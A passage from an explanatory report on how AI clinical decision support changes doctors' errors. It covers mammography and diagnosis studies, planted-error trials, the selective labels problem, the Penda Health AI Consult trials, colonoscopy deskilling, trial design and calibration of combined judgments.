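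They then used regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the software. The difference between the two estimates is the software's effect for that combination of reader and cancer. After plotting these effects, they divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, and checked the pattern against the raw results.

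| | 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 6 most discriminating readers, 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without software | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Change with software | +0.016 | −0.145 |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.003 to +0.028 | −0.257 to −0.034 |
| Approximate change in cancers found | 32 more in 1,980 readings | 13 fewer in 90 readings |

The software had correctly marked about four-fifths of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones. That could explain why it helped with the easier cancers and hindered with the harder ones. Advice can induce an error only in someone who would otherwise have been right, and the best readers were right about the harder cancers more often. They found 40% of them without help, while the other readers found 29%.

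This analysis was exploratory and may overstate the larger effect. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the group cutoffs after seeing where the effects changed direction, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups. The six best readers may also have been partly lucky in their unaided readings, in which case they would have done worse on another reading with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence, since sensitivity is part of the ability score. If the six readers' whole advantage on the harder cancers had been luck, their sensitivity would have fallen by about 11 percentage points, most of the observed 14.5-point drop.

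The earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues offers some independent support. They assembled 60 sets of mammograms, including 30 cancers, and deliberately chose 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers using the software found 52% of the cancers, while 19 others without it found 68%.

| Software's output | Cancers | Found with software | Found without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
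| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The researchers added the second group only after the first group's results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with software did worse even on cancers the software had marked correctly. They also recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects a difference between the two groups of readers, the harm from the software would be about 16 points where it marked nothing and only about 4 where it marked the wrong area.

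Researchers say that people make an omission error when they fail to act because a machine gave no warning, and a commission error when they adopt a machine's wrong answer. In an earlier evaluation, the software marked about two harmless areas per case. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these frequent false marks encouraged omission errors, because readers learned to discount the marks and were unusually reassured by a mammogram that had none.

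This software dates from the 1990s, and current programs miss different cancers and raise fewer false alarms, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about today's breast screening. Advice may still help some readers and harm others, and years of experience may not predict which. In the lung pathology trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones gained 4.4. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which covered 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that neither years of experience nor specialist training reliably predicted who would benefit. A hospital may therefore have to measure the effect on its own readers.

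### Language models making their own mistakes

Doctors often follow language models on difficult cases, whether or not the model is right. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a program that combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. Five junior endocrinologists diagnosed 82 cases of uncommon diseases, then reconsidered each one after seeing the program's diagnoses. Their first choice was right in 34.6% of cases before the advice and in 47.6% to 56.1% after it, depending on the doctor. The program alone was right in 57.3%.

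The correction rate, the share of a specialist's initial errors that advice corrected, ranged from 35.4% to 47.2%. The identity gives a rough estimate of the misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that the specialist changed to wrong ones. At the middle of the published range, the specialists corrected about 41% of their errors, or 27% of all cases. Their accuracy rose by only about 17 percentage points, so they must have changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones in about 10% of all cases. That implies a misleading rate of around 28%, though the published ranges allow anything from about 15% to 42%.

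Huang and colleagues write that the specialists rarely switched from a correct to an incorrect diagnosis when the program was wrong, but their other results suggest that such switches were fairly common. The program was wrong in 35 cases, and every specialist ended up wrong in at least 32 of them. Specialists with a misleading rate near 28% would each have lost about eight correct diagnoses and gained about 22. The advice was clearly worth having on these cases, but reporting only the net gain would leave out many new errors.

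Six other doctors saw the program's output from the start. Their final accuracy was similar, at 45.1% to 62.2%, and they agreed with the program less often. Because they gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, nobody can tell which of their errors the program caused. Their lower agreement might mean that early access to AI leaves doctors more independent, or it might reflect differences between the two groups, since three of these six doctors were residents.

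The information displayed with a model's answer may affect how doctors respond. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether the cited passages supported the model's answer. In 48 cases, the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. Citations also seemed to help, because physicians adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they saw support for it and 34.0% when they did not.

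These numbers do not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

Doctors also leave many errors uncorrected by ignoring good advice. In the same experiment, physicians had been wrong and the model right in 171 cases, and they rejected its answer in 61 of them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in treatment planning. In that study, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Panels of specialists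 had rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm.

Physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, good and bad, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations. No physician planned the same case with and without AI, so the study can measure the net benefit and the unused advice, but not how many errors the advice caused.

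Wu and colleagues also scored 24 AI systems working without a physician. Following the systems' recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Doctors may find omissions harder to catch than wrong recommendations because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete plan from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

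### What planted errors measure

Real AI errors can be too rare to study easily, so some researchers introduce errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. One group received error-free diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other received recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six written cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

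The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with error-free advice. All the physicians had been trained in AI, so the trial can't show whether training helped, but it did not fully protect them from the AI's mistakes.

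Qazi and colleagues attribute the fall to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it is the ordinary effect of giving people wrong information. The trial can't separate these explanations, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), came closer to separating them. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's explanation, at least for advice of that kind. A doctor misled by a program has made an induced error under either explanation, but a remedy aimed only at excessive trust in machines might not prevent it.

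Other planted-error experiments have found larger effects. The same paper describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong AI suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *AI Consilium* reports that in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

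These experiments measure susceptibility, or how much worse doctors do when the advice is wrong. They do not measure the net effect of using AI, because the researchers decide how often it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice one group received on three of its six cases. If those errors did not affect accuracy on the other three, the 14.4-percentage-point difference in top-diagnosis accuracy came entirely from the cases with flawed advice, and physicians would have been about 28.8 points less accurate on them.

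This allows a rough estimate of accuracy for an AI with any error rate:

**expected accuracy with AI = 90.5% − 28.8% × share of cases in which the AI is wrong**

The net effect also depends on how accurate the physicians would have been without AI, which the trial did not measure. The last column uses an assumed accuracy of 80%.

| Share of cases in which the AI is wrong | Expected accuracy with AI | Net effect if unaided accuracy is 80% |
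|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | +10.5 points |
| 10% | 87.6% | +7.6 points |
| 18% | 85.3% | +5.3 points |
| 33% | 81.0% | +1.0 point |
| 50%, as in the trial | 76.1% | −3.9 points |

Nkansah and colleagues found error rates from 18% to 33% among five AI systems in simulated consultations. On these assumptions, the break-even error rate is about 36%, so even the worst system would leave physicians slightly better off. If the physicians would have been right in 85% of cases without AI, the break-even rate falls to about 19%, and the worst system would do more harm than good.

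The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Researchers can plant errors in cases that doctors would easily solve, whereas real errors often occur in cases that doctors also find hard, as most of the AI's errors did in the lung pathology trial, so real errors would cause fewer new mistakes than planted ones. But doctors who use a very reliable program for months may stop checking it and become more susceptible to its errors than participants who saw wrong advice in half of their cases.

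Studying a program's own errors in ordinary use would avoid both problems, but it would require many more cases. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and the model was wrong. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 88 such cases, which means about 1,350 decisions in total. If the model made half as many errors on cases the physicians could solve, the study would need twice as many decisions.

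## Randomised trials when part of the truth is hidden

The experiments on corrected and induced errors used cases whose answers the researchers already knew. In ordinary care, a doctor's decision often determines whether anyone learns the answer. If a doctor treats a patient who then recovers, researchers may never find out whether the patient needed treatment. A randomised trial can still show whether AI advice reduces errors, as long as researchers learn what happens to every patient the doctors leave untreated.

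### Treat or wait

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a patient with a chest infection antibiotics at once or wait to see whether the patient recovers. If the doctor waits, they will know within two weeks whether that was right. If the doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient recovers, the drug may have worked, or the infection might have cleared up without it.

| | Would recover untreated | Would get worse untreated |
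|---|---|---|
| Doctor waits | Correct, and the outcome shows it | A miss, and the outcome shows it |
| Doctor treats | A false alarm, but nobody can tell | Correct, but nobody can tell |

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. It makes simple error counts misleading. If doctors followed a program that recommended antibiotics for everyone, they would miss no infections, and a hospital that counted only misses would find no errors despite the unnecessary prescriptions.

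### How the unknown errors cancel

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a trial can measure how AI advice changes the total number of errors without knowing that total in either group. The trial randomises, for each case, whether the human sees the advice. These results are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
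| Left untreated, then got worse (misses) | 60 | 45 |
| Left untreated, then recovered (correct decisions to wait) | 640 | 675 |
| Treated | 300 | 280 |

The advice prevented 15 misses. The false alarms are hidden among the treated patients, but every patient who would recover untreated is either a false alarm or a correct decision to wait. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of these patients, *H*. There were 640 correct decisions to wait without AI and 675 with it, so the false alarms number *H* − 640 and *H* − 675 respectively. Subtracting cancels *H* and leaves about 35 fewer false alarms with AI. Misses and false alarms together therefore fall by about 50.

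**change in errors = change in misses − change in correct decisions to wait**

The trial can't show what share of all errors the advice prevented, because *H* could be anywhere from 675 to 940 in this example. If it is 675, errors fall from 95 to 45, by more than half. If it is 940, they fall from 360 to 310, by about a seventh. The result is also a net change, so it doesn't show how many errors the advice corrected and how many it caused.

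A miss may matter more than a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary prescription, so researchers can multiply the change in false alarms by a weight. If a false alarm counts one-tenth as much as a miss, the improvement is equivalent to preventing 18.5 misses. The weight matters most when advice reduces one type of error and increases the other.

### What the method assumes

The two groups must contain the same share of patients who would recover untreated, which random assignment achieves on average. A hospital that compared the winter before it adopted AI with the following summer could not rely on this. If the two periods differed by 20 of these patients per 1,000, the estimate would be off by 20 errors per 1,000.

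The advice must also affect patients only through the decision to treat or wait. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore require that the person being judged does not know whether the decision-maker saw the advice. In medicine this may not be enough. If a program reminds doctors to tell untreated patients when to come back, some of those patients may get help sooner and avoid getting worse, so misses would fall even if the doctors treated the same people.

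The remaining assumption is that researchers see the outcome for everyone left untreated. An undetected miss breaks this assumption, and researchers count it as a correct decision to wait, which makes both totals wrong. Suppose AI makes no difference, so each group has 60 misses and 640 correct decisions to wait. Suppose also that the hospital learns of 80% of the misses without AI but only 60% with it, perhaps because doctors reassure patients more firmly when the AI's advice matches their own judgement.

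| Per 1,000 patients | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded misses | 48 | 36 | −12 |
| Recorded correct decisions to wait | 652 | 664 | +12 |
| Estimated change in errors | | | −24 |

The trial would credit the program with preventing 24 errors when it prevented none.

A trial can mislead even when the same share of misses is detected in both groups. Suppose AI really reduces misses from 60 to 45 and correct decisions to wait from 640 to 635, so errors fall by 10. If the hospital finds 60% of the misses in each group and counts the rest as correct decisions to wait, recorded misses fall by nine and recorded correct decisions to wait fall by 11. The trial would then show two more errors with AI. Researchers can avoid this by following up every untreated patient, or by giving a definitive test to a random sample of them in both groups and weighting the results.

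The method also scores each decision only by what would have happened without treatment. It therefore counts treatment as correct even for a patient who would get worse with or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that accounting for what would happen under treatment generally requires stronger assumptions.

### A trial with judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge can release an arrested person on a signature or require a cash deposit. Cash bail corresponds to treatment in the medical example. If the judge requires it, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on a signature.

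The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Further rules turn the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation, and the analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. But the judge required cash bail about equally often, in 25% of cases without the advice and 26% with it. The advice did not significantly change misses, false alarms or the total error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases and describe the results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings.

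The same data can also give a range for how well the formula would do without a judge. They can't give an exact figure, because nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed the formula's advice to release defendants instead of requiring cash bail. The range was still narrow enough to show that the formula would require cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model given the same information as the formula.

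Another problem with bail data is that a new crime appears only if the police arrest the person again, so a release followed by an unsolved crime counts as correct. Courts know much more reliably whether someone missed a hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed missed hearings and again found no significant benefit from the advice.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. AI Consult, a program based on the language model GPT-4o, reads the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

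*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the introduction of AI Consult in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to have the program. The analysis included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

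A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the program or what the study was about. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began in March, and its error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
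|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The results reflect coaching and feedback as well as the program itself. In February, while clinicians were getting used to the program, the reductions were only 6.4% for diagnosis and 4.3% for treatment, and chance could explain both. Penda then began coaching clinicians who had AI Consult. It also told them how often they finished a visit with a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues.

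Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits and agreed poorly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A systematic difference in how the two groups wrote their notes is a more serious concern.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered, and Korom and colleagues caution that the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

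Their data also show why patients' later behaviour can be a poor guide to errors. Of the patients who raters thought had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they expected. A clinic that used patients going elsewhere as a sign of error would therefore look worse if its clinicians stopped prescribing inappropriate medicines.

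### Better care or better notes

The physicians rated care from the records alone, and the same care can look better in a fuller note. AI Consult had lengthened the notes by the end of the study, when the median was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Clinicians also had a reason to write notes that cleared the program's alerts, because Penda ranked them by their unresolved alerts. The physicians found between five and six fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits in the AI group. If fuller notes prevented that many poor ratings, they could account for the whole improvement without any change in diagnosis.

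Korom and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they discuss language models as raters. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They suggest that the larger effects may be explained by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work towards it. AI Consult had trained clinicians to write notes that a language model would approve of, and another language model then graded those notes. This explanation does not establish how much fuller notes influenced the physicians' ratings.

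Some of the results suggest that care improved too. The raters found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, and a prescription records something the clinician did, but the raters still relied on the notes to judge whether it was appropriate. The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, which depend most on what the clinician chose to write. Sending standardised patients to both groups, or recording a random sample of visits, would help to distinguish better care from better notes.

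### The later trial

Penda's clinics then took part in a larger test of patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the assignments telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of physicians decided which reported problems were treatment failures, which included symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

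Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted ratio is about 1.08, so the adjustment changed which group appeared to do better.

Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the other group. Still, the apparent benefit depends on a statistical model, and even the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

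The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. A trial of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences. The main outcome is also a poor measure of false alarms, since a patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic and recovers is unlikely to report a problem.

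Physicians again gave the AI group's records better ratings. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the raters may partly have been grading the program's text. The researchers found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs unnecessarily or diagnosed high blood pressure. A later analysis found that spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient.

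In the trial, AI Consult improved the records but did not clearly change what happened to patients within two weeks. That conclusion is narrower than the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), which emphasises the better ratings. Clinicians' reluctance to follow advice may partly explain the lack of a clear effect on patients. Of 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, about 92% were mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%.

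### When using AI changes the clinician

A trial that randomises cases compares how the same clinicians perform with and without advice. If using AI makes them better or worse at working alone, the results in the group without advice change too. Suppose doctors find 70% of cancers before a hospital adopts AI. After a year, they find 68% with its help and 60% without it. A trial that randomised cases at that point would report a gain of eight percentage points, even though doctors found more cancers before the hospital adopted AI.

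The opposite error is possible if clinicians learn from the AI, because they would then do better in both groups and the trial would underestimate the benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice on one case does not affect decisions on later ones, and they limited their analysis to first arrests to make this more plausible. But a judge who sees many scores could still learn from them or come to rely on them.

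Penda's clinicians appear to have learned from AI Consult's alerts. The share of visits in which the program's first verdict on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, because the clinicians were avoiding problems before the program pointed them out. However, the program that gave the alerts also gave these verdicts, and it based them on the clinicians' notes, so the clinicians might mainly have learned what to write.

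### Detection after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a Polish colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The centres studied were already taking part in a randomised trial of AI, and each centre's system switched the AI on or off automatically by date. The researchers could therefore examine what experienced doctors found on days without it.

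The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A trial that compared days with and without AI would use that lower rate as its baseline. If the same doctors found adenomas in 26% of examinations with AI, the trial would report a gain of 3.6 points, even though they had found more before they had AI. The MASAI trial of breast screening randomised women, not radiologists, so it could miss a similar decline in detection without AI if the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups.

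The main objection is still that patients were not randomised between the two periods, so the two groups may have differed. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 35% of the earlier cases and 40% of the later ones, so the patients may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

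The results also leave it unclear whether the fall matters clinically. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI and 0.063 after it, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial change in either direction. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

It is also uncertain whether the doctors lost skill. They knew when the AI was off, and might have searched less carefully on those days because they had grown used to its help. Patients would face the same risk either way, but a reminder might restore a doctor's attention, whereas regaining lost skill would take practice.

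The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, in which experienced doctors' unassisted detection barely changed after a period of using AI. The trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so both studies could be right if exposure to AI mainly made doctors less likely to notice tiny adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

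### Choosing what to randomise

To detect changes in skill, a trial needs a comparison group of clinicians who do not use the AI.

| What the trial randomises | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The immediate effect of advice | Changes in clinicians' skill affect both groups |
| Clinicians | The immediate effect plus changes in skill | Colleagues can pass on what they learn |
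| Clinics | The same, including what colleagues learn from each other | Needs many clinics |
| Clinics, with periods when the AI is off | The immediate effect and changes in skill separately | Patients temporarily lose any benefit of the AI |

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians partly because they doubted that a clinician could switch between working with and without AI Consult without being affected. But clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings. In the earlier Penda study, one clinician reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If the comparison group improves in this way, the trial will underestimate the program's benefit.

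Previous use of AI can cause a similar problem. Penda had introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024, so many clinicians in both comparison groups had probably used it already. Neither study can show how these clinicians would have performed if they had never used AI.

Randomising whole clinics reduces the exchange of ideas but makes a trial less precise, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

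**design effect = 1 + (patients per group − 1) × correlation between patients in the same group**

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. With the same correlation but only 16 clinics of about 580 patients each, the design effect would be about 4.3, and the trial's 9,347 analysed patients would provide as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. With so few clinics, one group is also more likely to have, by chance, more patients who would recover untreated. Ben-Michael and colleagues' calculation depends on the groups being equal in that respect.

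Large health systems can assign AI tools to whole facilities at random. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the US Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with an AI device and used 97 others for comparison. Doctors at all skill levels found adenomas more often at the facilities with the device. This kind of comparison measures the combined effect of the device's help and any change in the doctors who use it.

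Switching the AI off on randomly chosen days would show whether it reduces mistakes or relocates them. Suppose doctors at clinics without AI find adenomas in 28% of examinations, while doctors at clinics with AI find them in 31% when it is on and 25% when it is off.

**total effect (31 − 28 = +3) = immediate help (31 − 25 = +6) + change in unaided performance (25 − 28 = −3)**

The program is still worth having in this example, but half of its immediate benefit only makes up for what the doctors have lost. If it failed or the hospital stopped paying for it, patients would be worse off than if the hospital had never adopted it.

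Penda could run such periods by using AI Consult's "shadow mode" on random days for clinicians who normally see the alerts. In the first study, this mode recorded the tool's verdicts for the comparison group without showing them. Researchers would have to judge those visits against something other than AI Consult's verdicts, and follow the patients long enough to find what clinicians missed. They would also need to repeat the test over months or years, because three months of data can't show whether a loss of skill grows, levels off or disappears once clinicians practise without help.

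## Calibration of combined human-AI judgments

Trials and audits usually score a diagnosis as right or wrong, but many AI programs give their advice as a probability, and doctors also act on how likely they think a disease is. A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 3% may send a patient home, while one who puts it at 20% may order a biopsy. If doctors and programs together underestimate the chance of disease, doctors can miss cases and will order fewer of the tests that would reveal them.

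### How to measure calibration

Judgments are calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a doctor gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of disease, about 70% of them should turn out to have it. A single patient either has the disease or doesn't, so calibration can only be assessed across a group of cases.

A reliability table sorts patients by stated probability and shows what share of each group had the disease. In this invented example, doctors using an AI program assess 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have unusual symptoms.

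| Stated probability | Patients | Had the disease: all patients | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 10% | 5% of 500 | 35% of 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 50% | 50% of 150 | 50% of 50 |
| 90% | 200 | 90% | 98% of 150 | 66% of 50 |

The judgments are perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 patients as a whole but badly calibrated for those with unusual symptoms. If the doctors treat 10% as ruling the disease out and 90% as confirming it, they make 80 errors in these two rows. Patients with unusual symptoms account for 52 of those errors, although they are a fifth of all patients. This pattern could arise if the program corrected the doctors' mistakes on typical patients but failed on the same unusual patients as the doctors did.

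Expected calibration error summarises the gaps in a reliability table:

**expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the row × gap between stated probability and observed frequency)**

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by number of patients, is 0 for all 1,000 patients. For the 200 with unusual symptoms, it is (100 × 0.25 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 0.24) ÷ 200, or about 0.19. Chance also produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated doctor is 80% sure of each of ten diagnoses, the share that are correct will differ from 80% by about ten percentage points on average. A hospital therefore needs many cases from a small subgroup to tell whether its judgments about those patients are miscalibrated.

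Good calibration is not enough to make judgments useful. In the example, 34% of the patients have the disease, so a doctor who told every patient "34%" would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the sick from the healthy. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower is better. Telling everyone 34% scores 0.224, while the doctors in the table score 0.122. The score has three parts:

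**Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution**

Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is. Calibration error here is the average squared gap in the reliability table, and resolution measures how well the judgments separate patients with different risks. For patients with unusual symptoms, the doctors' Brier score is 0.278. They would have had a better score, 0.25, if they had given each of these patients a 50% chance of having the disease.

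### Combining a probability with a clinician's answer

A hospital can let doctors decide how to use a program's probability, or it can combine that probability with the doctor's opinion by formula. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) proposed such a formula in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. For each possible diagnosis, it multiplies the program's probability by the chance that this clinician would give the answer they gave if that diagnosis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

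Suppose the program gives a patient a 30% chance of disease and the clinician diagnoses the disease. The clinician makes this diagnosis in 80% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't.

| | Program's probability | Chance the clinician says "disease" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| No disease | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

**combined probability = 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07) = 77%**

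If the clinician had said "no disease", the same calculation would give 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on photographs that people and image-recognition programs had sorted into categories. They first adjusted the programs' probabilities, because such programs tend to be overconfident and the rule does not correct for this. On one set of images, a person was wrong about 4.6% of the time, a program about 6.1% and the combination about 2.9%. On a set of distorted images, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. In one case, the person mistook a bear for a dog, but the program gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and the combination still chose "bear", with a probability of 74%.

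The rule also requires an accurate figure for the clinician's sensitivity, which a hospital will overestimate if it never learns of some missed cases. If the clinician in the example detects 60% of cases instead of 80%, the chance of disease after an answer of "no disease" is 16%, not 9%.

### When the same evidence counts twice

The rule assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the program's probability is unrelated to the clinician's answer. Kerrigan and colleagues found only weak dependence in their data, but the people in their data had labelled the images without help from the programs. A clinician who has seen the program's output may be influenced by it, which would violate the assumption.

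The effect is easiest to see among patients with a 30% chance of disease, according to the program. The figures for the clinician who relies on the program are invented.

| How the clinician uses the program | Says "disease" about sick patients | Says "disease" about healthy patients | Correct probability after "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Leans on it | 90% | 50% | 44% |
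| Echoes it | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Suppose the clinician in the last row says "disease" whenever the program gives 30% or more. That answer adds no information to the program's report, so the right probability is still 30%. But the clinician's overall record might show 80% sensitivity and 10% false positives. A hospital that put those figures into the rule would calculate a 77% chance of disease for a group of patients in which only 30% were ill.

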